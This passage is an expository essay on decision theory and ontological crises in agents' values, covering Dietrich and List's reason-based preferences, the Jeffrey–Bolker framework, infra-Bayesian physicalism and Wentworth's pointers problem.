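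3. In the smaller state, x and x′ have the same salient properties, and so do y and y′. By Axiom 1 the agent is indifferent within each pair, so by transitivity x compares with y exactly as x′ compares with y′.

The two answers therefore agree, so the weighing relation is well defined. It is also unique for the pairs of combinations that matter, which are those the agent can face together in some possible state.

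Without the closure assumption the theorem fails. Dietrich and List's counterexample has three alternatives and three unnamed properties, but hotels make it easier to follow. Hotel a has a pool and is quiet, hotel b has a pool and a restaurant, and hotel c has none of these. The traveller can be in three states:

- With pool and quiet salient, the traveller prefers b to the other two and is indifferent between a and c.
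- With pool and restaurant salient, the traveller is indifferent between b and c and prefers both to a.
- With all three properties salient, the traveller is indifferent among all the hotels.

These preferences satisfy Axioms 1 and 2, but no single weighing relation can represent them. When pool and quiet are salient, b's only salient property is the pool and c has none, and the traveller prefers b to c. When pool and restaurant are salient, a's only salient property is the pool and c again has none, but the traveller prefers c to a. A single weighing relation would have to rank {pool} both above and below ∅. The preferences can satisfy both axioms only because the example excludes the state in which the pool alone is salient. If that state were possible, Axiom 2 would require the traveller to prefer b to c and c to a in it, while Axiom 1 would require indifference between a and b, so nobody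 with such preferences could satisfy both axioms.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose the set of possible states is subset-closed, meaning that whenever the agent can focus on a set of properties, they can also focus on any subset of it. Then the family satisfies Axioms 1 and 3 if and only if a separable weighing relation generates it.

A weighing relation is separable if adding the same further properties to two combinations never changes their order. In symbols, A ≥ B if and only if A ∪ T ≥ B ∪ T, for any set T of properties that are in neither A nor B and can occur together with each of them. In the proof, Dietrich and List cancel the properties that two combinations share and compare the remaining ones.

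The simplest separable agents give each property a fixed weight and add up the weights. If healthy has a weight of 2 and sweet a weight of 1, the four cakes score 3, 2, 1 and 0, which reproduces the ranking above. Philosophers describe this as weighing reasons for and against. Dietrich and List point out that one can say without qualification that a property counts in favour of whatever has it only if the agent's preferences are separable. For the eater who wants sweet cakes to be indulgent, health counts in favour of some cakes and against others.

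Neither theorem guarantees that the weighing relation is transitive. Suppose a buyer can choose among three cars: a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and green, and a Hybrid that is big and green. The buyer's weighing relation puts {fast} above {big}, {big} above {green}, and {green} above {fast}. This cycle need not make the buyer's preferences cyclic in any one state, because no state presents all three single-property combinations at once. When speed and size are salient, for instance, the buyer sees the cars as {fast, big}, {fast} and {big}. If the market also contained a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only green, a buyer with all three properties in mind would have cyclic preferences over them. The same weighing relation can therefore produce transitive preferences over one set of alternatives and cyclic preferences once new alternatives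 are added. The philosophical paper includes a theorem that Axioms 1 and 2 do guarantee a complete and transitive weighing relation if, for every possible combination of properties, some alternative has exactly those properties.

### What stays the same when preferences change

Dietrich and List's theory treats the weighing relation as the fixed part of an agent's psychology, whereas standard theory treats a preference order over fully described outcomes as fixed. They interpret the weighing relation thinly, as a disposition to prefer alternatives with some salient properties to alternatives with others, or more richly, as a set of judgements about which combinations of properties are better. On either interpretation, the agent need not be aware of it.

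Dietrich and List use a version of the prisoner's dilemma to show how much a fixed weighing relation can explain. Two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both players weigh combinations by adding up the payoffs mentioned in them. If only her own payoff is salient to a player, she sees 3 or 1 from defecting, depending on what the other does, and 2 or 0 from cooperating, so she defects. If the other player's payoff is salient too, she sees totals of 4 or 3 from cooperating and 3 or 2 from defecting, so she cooperates, even though she weighs payoffs in the same way.

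Dietrich and List extend the theory to gambles by giving each combination A a number W(A). The utility of x in state M is W(M(x)), and the agent ranks gambles by their expected utility. Standard expected utility theory is the special case in which M never changes and contains enough properties to tell apart any alternatives the agent might value differently.

Many economists would instead explain a change of preference by describing the alternatives more finely, holding the agent's preferences over these finer alternatives fixed, and attributing every apparent change to new information about which of them will result. The 2011 paper opens with cases that are difficult to explain this way, such as a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. He may have learned something from the crash, but it is hard to believe that he simply received new information about the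 consequences of giving to charity. Dietrich and List add that someone who grows rich and stops caring about poverty may not have forgotten any facts about it.

Dietrich and List accept that information explains some changes in preference, but they object to explaining all of them this way. Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so the agent must have considered every fine-grained outcome from the start. Learning also tends to rule out possibilities permanently, whereas people switch back and forth between preferences as their surroundings change. And an agent with fixed preferences has no reason to restrict their own future choices. Yet a man fighting an addiction to alcohol may refuse to enter a bar because he expects that the attractions of wine will become salient inside and reverse his preference against drinking. A defender of fixed preferences could treat "wine with a craving"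 and "wine without a craving" as separate outcomes, but enough distinctions of this kind would recreate the enormous list of outcomes that Dietrich and List find psychologically implausible.

### Two ontologies, and what the theory does not cover

There is a way to keep preferences fixed that Dietrich and List find more promising. It involves two lists of alternatives, the modeller's and the agent's own. The modeller's list is X, the objective alternatives. The agent has a second list of subjective alternatives, which are the objective ones as the agent perceives them. In each context C, a perception function p assigns to every objective alternative x a subjective one, p(x). The agent has stable preferences over the subjective alternatives, and these determine what they prefer in the modeller's terms:

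x ≽ y in context C if and only if p(x) ≥ p(y).

A person who perceives a caffè latte and an Australian flat white as the same drink will be indifferent between them. Once they notice a difference, the same underlying preferences may favour one over the other. To recover the original theory, let p(x) be the set of salient properties of x, so that ≥ is again the weighing relation. The two versions yield the same preferences in every context. They differ in whether the agent's preferences change or only the agent's perception of the alternatives, and Dietrich and List leave that question to psychology.

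The rule has the same form as U(t(s′)), the repair for the warm room, with p in place of the translation t. Somebody had to work out t in the warm room, but the modeller in Dietrich and List's theory knows from the start what the objective alternatives and properties are, and which alternatives have which properties.

Dietrich and List study changes in what an agent attends to, not discoveries that the world consists of different things. In one of their examples, an ordinary wine drinker may always have had some information about a wine's acidity and oak without being moved by it. When those features start to matter to the drinker, the bottles and the facts about them stay the same. The theory does allow for an agent who previously could not conceive of some property, but even then the modeller had already listed the property and the alternatives that have it.

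Suppose we replace every alternative in X, so that lists of velocities take the place of "warm room" and "cold room". A weighing relation that puts {warm} above ∅ still makes sense, because it ranks sets of properties, not rooms. But to apply it, we need M(x) for each new alternative, so we have to know which lists of velocities count as warm. The old extension of "warm" contains no such lists, so someone has to decide how the intension applies to them. A bare utility function combines how much warmth matters with what counts as warm. The theory separates them, and only how much warmth matters carries over to the new alternatives without translation.

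### Politeness, chocolate and morality

The cakes and cars have the same properties wherever they appear, but whether taking a slice of cake is polite depends on what else is on the plate. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, therefore attach properties to pairs of an option and the context in which someone chooses it. An option property, such as being fat-free, depends only on the option. A context property, such as the presence of luxury goods on the menu, depends only on the context. A relational property, such as being the largest slice on offer, depends on both.

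The choice situation can now influence an agent in two ways. It can change which properties are salient, which Dietrich and List call context-variance. Or the agent can care about the situation itself, or about how an option relates to it, which they call context-relatedness. Four imaginary dinner guests show the difference. Bonnie takes the largest fruit available. Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, and considers size only after that. Coco doesn't mind which fruit he gets unless there is chocolate in the basket, because the smell makes him hungry and then he wants the largest. William is as polite as Pauline until he smells chocolate and as greedy as Bonnie afterwards. Suppose the basket holds two small apples and one big banana, and the host then adds a small chocolate-covered pear:

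| Guest | Choice before the pear | Choice after the pear | Context-variant? | Context-related? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Banana | Banana | No | No |
| Pauline | An apple | An apple | No | Yes |
| Coco | Any fruit | Banana | Yes | No |
| William | An apple | Banana | Yes | Yes |

Standard theory can account only for Bonnie. Dietrich and List suggest that context-variance is often associated with lapses of rationality, such as being swayed by the wording of a question, while context-relatedness is often associated with sophisticated behaviour, such as following a social norm.

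The line between the two is less firm than the table suggests. Dietrich and List prove that for every agent whose salient properties change with the context, there is another whose salient properties never change and who makes the same choices. Coco, for example, might always have both size and the presence of chocolate in mind, and rank fruits by size only when there is chocolate. We cannot tell from his choices alone whether his attention shifted or he had a more complicated ranking all along. This weakens the case for treating the weighing relation as the stable part of an agent, since part of what looks stable depends on which of two equivalent descriptions we pick. The descriptions can still lead to different predictions about new situations, and Dietrich and List would choose between them partly on other evidence, such as what people report about their own thinking.

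*What Matters and How it Matters* (2017) applies the same structure to moral theories. The salient properties become the ones that ought to count in a given context, and the weighing relation specifies which combinations of them outweigh others. Together these determine which available options are permissible. For a utilitarian, the relevant properties have the form "total welfare is w", and higher values of w outweigh lower ones. A satisficing utilitarian needs only one property, that total welfare is at least 0.8 times what any available alternative would produce.

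This property is relational, and it can make an option's permissibility depend on what else is available. Suppose three policies would produce total welfare of 100, 85 and 70. The utilitarian permits only the first. The satisficer's threshold is 80, so the satisficer permits the first two but not the third. If the best policy becomes unavailable, the threshold drops to 68 and the satisficer permits both remaining policies. Similarly, under a rule of politeness against taking the largest slice of cake, taking the medium slice is acceptable only if there is a larger one. No fixed ranking of the slices can represent this rule, but it can be represented by a ranking of properties that includes "not the largest on offer".

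Dietrich and List also use the framework to explain how two moral theories can agree on every verdict and still be different theories. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories largely agree on what people ought to do. If so, they could still differ on what makes those acts right. This resembles the case of the voter who always favoured older candidates when all of them were also experienced, except that the theories agree in every case they cover, so no new case would show which properties make an act right.

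### Could any evidence refute the theory?

Dietrich and List say that a full application of the theory requires hypotheses about which motivational states are possible, which observable contexts produce which states, and what the weighing relation is. Together these hypotheses imply definite preferences in every context, so observation can prove them wrong. This is their reply to the worry that a theorist could explain any behaviour by freely choosing the salient properties and the weighing relation.

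Even one hypothesis may be enough to make the theory testable. Suppose an agent can never have more than three properties in mind. Then an alternative can appear to the agent in at most 2³ = 8 ways in any given state of mind, so the agent can have at most eight levels of preference. A person who ranked nine dinners without ties in a single state of mind would refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis that the weighing relation is separable is also testable, as long as the agent's attention stays fixed. It implies that someone who prefers x to y should still prefer x after both acquire the same extra properties.

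In the 2016 paper, Dietrich and List concede that the theory becomes empty if it allows too many properties. If the properties include "being this slice of cake on this occasion", the theory can accommodate any choice by any agent and explains none of them. They argue that the standard theory has the same problem, since an economist who treats the same slice on two occasions as two different goods can make any behaviour look consistent. Other sciences also test theories only in combination with further assumptions. For example, when Mercury's orbit did not match Newton's theory, some astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan.

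This is a good reply to the charge that nothing could count against the theory. It also shows that the theory's predictions depend mostly on the list of properties. Dietrich and List's test for including a property is whether it could plausibly affect someone's choices. They don't derive the list from anything more basic.

### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's 2023 blog post *Dietrich and List on reasons* describes the theory as a rebranded and somewhat more flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory, which decision analysts have long used to evaluate options by lists of attributes. Dietrich and List's version is more flexible because which attributes count depends on the situation. Schwarz does not object to the theory as a model of preference, but doubts that it is a model of reasons.

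One difficulty is saying what it means for a property to be selected. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A theorist could claim that the only selected property is the colour of the cup, and that your weighing relation ranks red above blue. This claim predicts your choice correctly, even though colour is not part of your reason for it.

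Swapping the cups would help, because if you still choose the coffee when it comes in the blue cup, that is evidence against the colour theory. Dietrich and List similarly propose that a theorist should, as far as possible, count a property as salient only if it makes an observable difference to choice. They would also accept verbal reports and brain measurements as evidence. But swapping is possible only where the two properties can vary separately.

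Schwarz also asks what it is for a property to be selected, which we might still want to know even if we could always find out which properties are selected. Dietrich and List treat salience as primitive and leave the details to psychology. Schwarz suggests that they could define a selected property as one that is a reason for the agent's preference. That would exclude the colour of the cup, but they could not then explain reasons in terms of selected properties. The definition would also weaken the link between selection and attention, since it is not obvious that the properties people attend to are the ones that serve as their reasons.

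In another of Schwarz's examples, you are asked why you are carrying an umbrella and answer that it is raining. This is a perfectly good reason, but it is hard to place among the selected properties. Suppose your alternatives are described in enough detail to include everything you care about. It rains in both. In the first, roughly, you carry an umbrella, your arm is slightly uncomfortable, and you stay dry and warm. In the second, your hands are free and you get wet and cold. Unless you happen to like rain for its own sake, you prefer the first because you stay dry, not because of the rain.

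Schwarz concludes that reasons have two roles. Some describe what ultimately matters to a person, such as being warm. Others, such as the rain, are facts that suggest an option will promote what matters. Dietrich and List model only the first sort, while the economist Itai Sher has tried to model the second.

That seems right as a limit on the claim to have a general theory of reasons. It is a weaker objection to the account of preference, because the extension to gambles can account for the rain without calling it a reason. News of rain changes how likely you are to stay dry with and without an umbrella, and your preference for carrying one follows from the value you put on being dry. Dietrich and List distinguish deliberation that changes an agent's beliefs in this way from deliberation that changes which reasons motivate the agent.

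Learning more about the world can also change someone's instrumental reasons without changing what they ultimately care about. A person who learns that umbrellas are useless in a gale loses a reason to carry one in a storm, but cares about staying dry as much as before. Ordinary scientific progress mostly changes instrumental reasons, and the standard theory handles such changes well. A new model with no term for "dry" would raise a different problem, because the property the person ultimately cares about would need a translation.

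## Preferences over propositions instead of whole worlds

Dietrich and List's modeller must list all the alternatives and properties before the agent can rank anything. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey required much less. He attached both probability and value to propositions such as "the room is warm". The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms for the theory in 1966 and 1967, so it is now known as the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. Decision theorists still use it. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, discuss a 2017 book in which Richard Bradley reorganizes decision theory around it.

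### States, outcomes and propositions

In Savage's theory, the utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states that lead to them. This works only if the value of an outcome doesn't depend on anything still uncertain. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, tests this on one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. A swimmer might get cramp, so the value of the swim depends on how likely cramp is. A swimmer with cramp might drown, so the value of swimming and getting cramp depends on the chance of drowning, and so on. Broome allows that complete possible worlds might end the series, but nobody can think through a complete world.

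Savage also requires the agent to rank every way of pairing states with outcomes. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, give the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't. The agent has to rank this act even if they are sure that no act could have these effects. Because Savage keeps acts separate from states, the agent also cannot assign a probability to "I will choose this act".

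Jeffrey puts acts, states and outcomes into a single set of propositions. If the set contains A and B, it also contains "not A", "A or B" and "A and B". The agent ranks the propositions in the set, except those they are certain are false. Bolker's version also assumes that the set is atomless, so every proposition the agent ranks can be split into more specific ones. For example, "I swim" splits into "I swim and get cramp" and "I swim and don't get cramp", and these can be split further without ever reaching a complete world.

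### The averaging rule

The value of a proposition is called its desirability, U. If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The desirability of "A or B" is the average of the desirabilities of A and B, weighted by how likely each is, so "A or B" is never better than the better of the two or worse than the worse. In Herrmann and colleagues' example, a tourist in Los Angeles prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty, so the prospect of visiting one or the other should rank between the two.

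Suppose a caretaker looks after a room of old books and gives "the room is warm" a desirability of 10. The caretaker then notices that either the radiator or the sun could be heating it, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 given that the room is warm. Sunlight fades the bindings, so the caretaker gives "warm by radiator" a desirability of 12 and "warm by sun" only 7. These values are consistent with the old one, because 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 7 = 10.

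The old value of 10 did not determine the new ones. If r is the desirability of "warm by radiator" and s that of "warm by sun", the rule requires only that 0.6r + 0.4s = 10. A caretaker who didn't care about the source of the heat could choose 10 for both. One who hated sunlight could choose r = 20 and s = −5, and one who loved it could choose r = 0 and s = 25. The caretaker has to make one new judgement to settle r, and the rule then gives s = 25 − 1.5r.

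The desirability of "warm" can also change while the caretaker's tastes stay the same. In summer the radiator is mostly off, and the probabilities might become 0.2 for the radiator and 0.8 for the sun. The desirability of "warm" then falls to 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 7 = 8, though the values 12 and 7 have not changed. If "a visitor comes today" has a desirability of 9 in both seasons, then in winter the caretaker would rather learn that the room is warm, and in summer that a visitor is coming. In Dietrich and List's theory, by contrast, the place of {warm} in the weighing relation stays the same all year.

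Learning only that the room is warm does not cause such a shift. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, points out that under the usual Bayesian rule, learning a proposition leaves all probabilities conditional on it unchanged. The 0.6 and 0.4 are conditional on the room being warm, so they stay the same. They change when the caretaker learns something more specific, such as that the boiler has broken. Yablo also proposes a more general rule for cases where people learn that something is true and, in doing so, change their minds about what made it true.

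### What preferences reveal about probabilities

So far we have taken the caretaker's numbers as given. Bolker showed how to derive such numbers from preferences between propositions. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous in a certain sense, and they must meet two further conditions.

The first is a version of averaging without numbers: someone who prefers A to B must rank "A or B" strictly between them, and someone indifferent between A and B must also be indifferent between each of them and "A or B". The second, impartiality, concerns a test of whether two equally good propositions, A and B, are also equally probable. The agent takes a better proposition, C, incompatible with both, and compares "A or C" with "B or C". If A is less likely than B, C makes up a larger share of "A or C" than of "B or C", so "A or C" ranks higher. If the agent is indifferent between "A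 or C" and "B or C", A and B must be equally likely. Impartiality requires the test to give the same answer whichever C the agent uses. Broome admits that the axiom is slightly unsatisfactory, because the explanation for it assumes the theory it is meant to support, but he finds one of Savage's postulates no better.

Any preferences that satisfy these axioms can be represented by assigning each proposition a probability and a desirability, but usually more than one assignment fits. Suppose the caretaker thinks the room is as likely to be warm as not, and gives "not warm" a desirability of −10. The table shows these numbers beside a second set that fits the same preferences.

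| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | Second probability | Second desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm by radiator | 0.30 | 12 | 0.48 | 7.5 |
| Warm by sun | 0.20 | 7 | 0.27 | 5.2 |
| Warm | 0.50 | 10 | 0.75 | 6.7 |
| Not warm | 0.50 | −10 | 0.25 | −20 |

The second set comes from multiplying each probability by 1 + 0.05U and dividing each desirability by the same amount. It obeys the averaging rule and ranks every proposition in the same order, provided that none has an original desirability of −20 or less. We therefore can't tell from these preferences whether the caretaker thinks the room is 50% or 75% likely to be warm. The radiator's share of the warm cases is 60% in one set and 64% in the other. Preferences determine a single set of probabilities only when desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

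Savage's theory yields unique probabilities because its agents also rank artificial gambles, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey thought that avoiding such gambles was the main advantage of his own theory. Without them, though, the weights in the averaging rule have to come partly from evidence about the agent's beliefs, not from preferences alone.

### News and causes

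The best-known objection to Jeffrey is that desirability measures how good it would be to learn that something is true, which can differ from how good it would be to make it true. Broome illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose you are 90% sure that your twin will do whatever you do. Then the desirability of "I act nicely" is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and that of "I act nastily" is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6, which suggests that you should be nice. But your choice has no effect on your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty. Most writers on such cases conclude that a selfish person should be nasty.

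Broome replies that this objection is a problem for a theory of decision but not for a theory of valuation, since you would be right to be pleased if you learned that you were going to act nicely. Herrmann and colleagues add that using Jeffrey's propositions doesn't commit anyone to choosing the act with the highest desirability. A causal decision theorist, who recommends acts for what they bring about, can use the same propositions and calculate differently. The hope that values attached to propositions will survive a new ontology is about valuation, so the objection does little to weaken it.

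### Demski's case against reductive utility

That hope appears in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020). Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues against a view called reductive utility. On this view, an agent has beliefs about possible physical configurations of the universe, and a utility function on those configurations gives its preferences. The function is also computable, which means a program could calculate the utility of any world to any desired precision.

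On the reductive view, an agent that cares about beauty in a universe made of quarks needs a utility function that can detect beauty in arrangements of quarks. If physicists later replace quarks with something else in their theories, that function no longer works. Demski would start from what the agent can think about. The agent infers both tables and quarks from experience, so propositions about either can belong to the same set, each with its own desirability. The agent can value a beautiful table without first knowing what tables are made of, and it can later add beliefs about quarks without giving up its beliefs about tables.

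The warm room shows how this might ease an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent gives "warm" a desirability of 10 and "not warm" −10, and then learns about molecules. Let M be some proposition about their velocities. By the averaging rule,

U(M) = P(warm | M)·U(M and warm) + P(not warm | M)·U(M and not warm).

If the agent has learned from thermometer readings that the room is 90% likely to be warm when M is true, and if it doesn't care about the molecular details beyond whether the room is warm, then U(M) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. Conditional probabilities replace the translation t from new states to old ones, and the agent can learn them gradually and hold them with some uncertainty.

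This improves on a utility function that stops working. But the averaging rule doesn't provide the 90% or the assumption that the details don't matter. It also doesn't help with the room with a supersonic wind of extremely cold gas, because anyone unsure whether to call that room warm already knows what the molecules are doing and is unsure what "warm" was supposed to cover.

Demski's other complaint is about computability. Suppose your utility is 10 if you ever press a button and −10 if you never do. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can output 10 as soon as it finds a press. If there is no press, it can never stop and output −10, because there might be one tomorrow. So this simple utility function is not computable.

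The agent may still be able to compute the desirabilities it needs. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, and so on. The desirability of its situation starts at 0. After one day without a press, the chance that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and the desirability falls to about −3.3. After three days without a press, the chance is 1/9 and the desirability is about −7.8. The agent can calculate these values without evaluating any complete history.

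Demski would go further and replace the utility function with expectations that the agent keeps revising, as in logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims before one has finished reasoning about them. The expectations only need to be hard to exploit with a series of bets. Demski admits that in more complicated versions of the button problem, where delay has some benefit, such an agent could forever put off pressing the button while always expecting to press it eventually.

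In a later comment, Demski called the contrast in the post a false dichotomy. The post had combined two separate steps for illustration, defining utility without worlds and allowing it to be uncomputable, and only the first matters for ontological crises.

### A hint of a solution

A reviewer whose comments are printed with Demski's post agrees that ontology is a real problem for utility functions on physical worlds, but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework "only offers some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change the desirabilities of those propositions. It would also need proofs that an agent built this way behaves sensibly. Demski expects logical induction to provide much of this, but the reviewer is not convinced.

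This criticism seems right. The calculation for M started with M already in the agent's set of propositions and a probability linking it to warmth. Before the agent had thought of molecules, M had no desirability. Jeffrey and Bolker describe what makes a set of values coherent, but they don't explain how to extend those values when someone discovers a new kind of thing.

A change in physics might even change the logical rules that propositions obey. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honour, raised this as a philosophical challenge to the theorem about preferences. In classical physics, a proposition corresponds to a set of possible positions and momentums, and such sets obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". In quantum mechanics, propositions correspond to subspaces of an abstract space of states, which don't obey all of these rules.

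The reviewer also doubts the argument about computability. Suppose someone picks a random program at the beginning of time, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can easily simulate this process. But the chance that the button is ever pressed is the chance that a random program ever halts, and no algorithm can calculate that to any desired precision. Moving from worlds to propositions doesn't help here, so Demski's example may have worked because its probabilities were unusually convenient.

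Herrmann and colleagues make a more cautious case for the framework. They value it for letting agents have beliefs about their own choices and ignore what they consider impossible, but they don't claim that it solves every problem of an agent that is part of the world it models. Ignoring the impossible has a drawback, because people often learn from thinking about what they would have done in situations that didn't arise. In the discussion under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a defender of the framework suggested treating such thoughts as preparation for similar future situations. Another participant worried that, in puzzles where a predictor pays people according to how they would choose, an agent would then have to lose money once before learning to do better.

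### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The reviewer also argues that we can deal with ontology without giving up utility functions, because infra-Bayesian physicalism does so. Kosoy and Appel (2021) introduced this theory in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. It builds on their earlier work on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a way to analyse learning when we can't assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set.

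Kosoy and Appel first consider resolving an ontological crisis by giving every physical hypothesis a translation into the ontology of the agent's values. They object that this makes some absurd hypotheses look too simple. Once a hypothesis contains a rule for recognizing paperclips, adding that a constant of nature doubles whenever all the paperclips are red makes it only slightly more complex. An agent that favours simple hypotheses would give this one far too much weight.

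They propose instead that value belongs to the computations that the universe runs. The agent evaluates a hypothesis in three steps:

1. It starts with the hypothesis's own list of physical states, which might involve atoms or quantum fields, and with beliefs about how those states depend on the results of computations.
2. It applies a mathematical operation, the bridge transform, to work out which computations the universe runs if the hypothesis is true.
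3. It discards the physical states and applies its utility function to the computations.

Roughly, the universe runs a computation if and only if something physical depends on the result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of 7 × 9. The universe runs this computation if someone enters 7 × 9 into a working calculator, or arranges 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

Every hypothesis leads to the same domain in the third step, so an agent's utility function still applies when it switches from describing the world in terms of atoms to quantum fields. De Blanc suggested defining goals over an agent's inputs, which has the same advantage, but here the agent can also care about things it will never observe.

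Someone still has to specify which computations matter. For an agent that wants diamonds, Kosoy and Appel would choose a theory of physics that defines "diamond" and write a program that simulates the world under that theory. A history containing diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the corresponding simulation. Defining diamond by its chemical properties and defining it by its quantum-mechanical structure might give the same results in our universe but different results in others, and Kosoy and Appel say neither definition is uniquely correct. For the warm room, someone would have to put the 20 °C cut-off into the program.

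When a reader asked how the theory identifies the right ontology, a co-author replied that it assumes facts about computations are the correct ontology and translates other ontologies into it. An agent built on this assumption avoids the crisis. But someone who values actual diamonds, and thinks a running computation is irrelevant, has been given no reason to accept the assumption.

### The monotonicity principle

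The original theory also restricts what an agent can want. Under its monotonicity principle, running more computations never makes things worse if the results of the computations are held fixed. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it sees a red room and whether it sees a green one. Seeing both must be at least as good as seeing only one, and seeing only one must be at least as good as seeing neither, so the agent cannot prefer seeing neither room to seeing just the green one.

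The restriction arises because the original bridge transform can show that a computation is running but never that it isn't, since a closer look at the world might always reveal a hidden process that runs it. Suppose the agent assigns a loss of 5 to seeing the green room and 0 to seeing neither room. Even if it prevents every case of seeing the green room that it knows about, there could be a hidden one. The agent judges by the worst case, so it counts a loss of at least 5 either way and has no reason to prevent the cases it knows about.

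It follows that the destruction of everything that matters is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating an extra, disconnected world can never be bad on balance. Many people would disagree, since they can imagine worlds with so much suffering that it would be better if those worlds did not exist. Kosoy and Appel call this odd and suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that something may be wrong with the mathematics, or that we should perhaps accept the strange conclusions. They also argue that an AI system with a monotonic version of a person's values would do nearly what the person wanted in most realistic situations. It might go wrong if it had to choose between the end of everything and a future the person would consider even worse.

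*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a new bridge transform. Roughly speaking, the agent no longer assumes that extra computations might be running when nothing in its beliefs requires them. It can then believe that a computation isn't running and want to keep it that way.

Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and warned that the theory would lose two useful properties. The first is that narrowing down a hypothesis never adds new possibilities about which computations are running. The 2025 post gives a small counterexample in which the new transform violates this. The second is that when an agent refines its ontology, such as by moving from a description in terms of everyday objects to a compatible one in terms of atoms, the finer description always tells it at least as much about which computations are running. The original transform guarantees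 this. Losing that guarantee is a problem here because the theory's appeal is that values survive such moves. Kosoy and Appel also expected the change to harm an agent's ability to learn, and the 2025 post describes the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents as the biggest remaining gap.

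## Features that different models of the world share

Kosoy and Appel avoid ontological crises by choosing a domain for values in advance (the computations that the universe runs) and translating every hypothesis into it. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also work on AI alignment, instead look for features that any good model of the same environment would have to contain. Their work grew out of a difficulty that Wentworth described in 2020.

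### The pointers problem

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what people do observe. Someone who looks at a tree receives only light and infers the tree from it. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the fact that people mostly value latent variables. For example, most people want even strangers they will never meet to be happy, and they want that happiness to be real, which a photograph of a smile cannot guarantee.

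Wentworth finds it puzzling that people care about how things actually are, rather than about their own estimates, even though the things they care about are defined by their own model of the world. Some terms in that model may not refer to anything real. For example, a person may want ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system should do for this person.

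To make the problem precise, Wentworth represents a person as an agent whose model is a network of variables, X, most of them latent. The agent chooses actions that maximize its expected utility, E[u(X)], according to its own model. It may never learn the actual value of u(X). Suppose you pay to have your name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If someone removes the plaque just before launch, you won't get what you wanted, even though you will never find out.

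An AI system that wants to help such a person could try several ways of learning what they value:

- It could show the person pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking. But if a genocide doesn't appear in the pictures, the person won't mark that world down, and the system may conclude that people mind only the genocides they hear about.
- It could list its possible actions and ask the person to rank those. But the person can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit their model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's.
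- It could watch what the person does. But people's choices depend on their estimates, and reveal nothing about how much they value things they cannot affect, such as the happiness of distant strangers.

The pointers problem is to find which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to explain what "correspond" means.

One reviewer of the essay thought the problem was important but not very new, because de Blanc had posed nearly the same one for a single agent that changes its model. The reviewer suggested fixing one loose model in which the person's values make sense, and requiring every more detailed hypothesis to include a map ι from its states to those of the loose model. If r is the reward in the loose model, the reward for a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). This is the same repair as in the warm room example, except that the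 agent starts with a translation for each hypothesis. It also resembles the arrangement Kosoy and Appel rejected because it makes some absurd hypotheses look simple.

Wentworth thinks some latent variables correspond to something outside the person's head. For example, an alien with a completely different model could still notice that the same pattern recurs in trees all over the Earth, and that examining one tree tells you something about the others.

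### Same predictions, different latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn this idea into two theorems in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, each with a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Both models have the same probability distribution over the observations, but Alice explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with a latent variable Λᴮ, which may be quite different. We want to know when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of Λᴮ could work out the value of Λᴬ.

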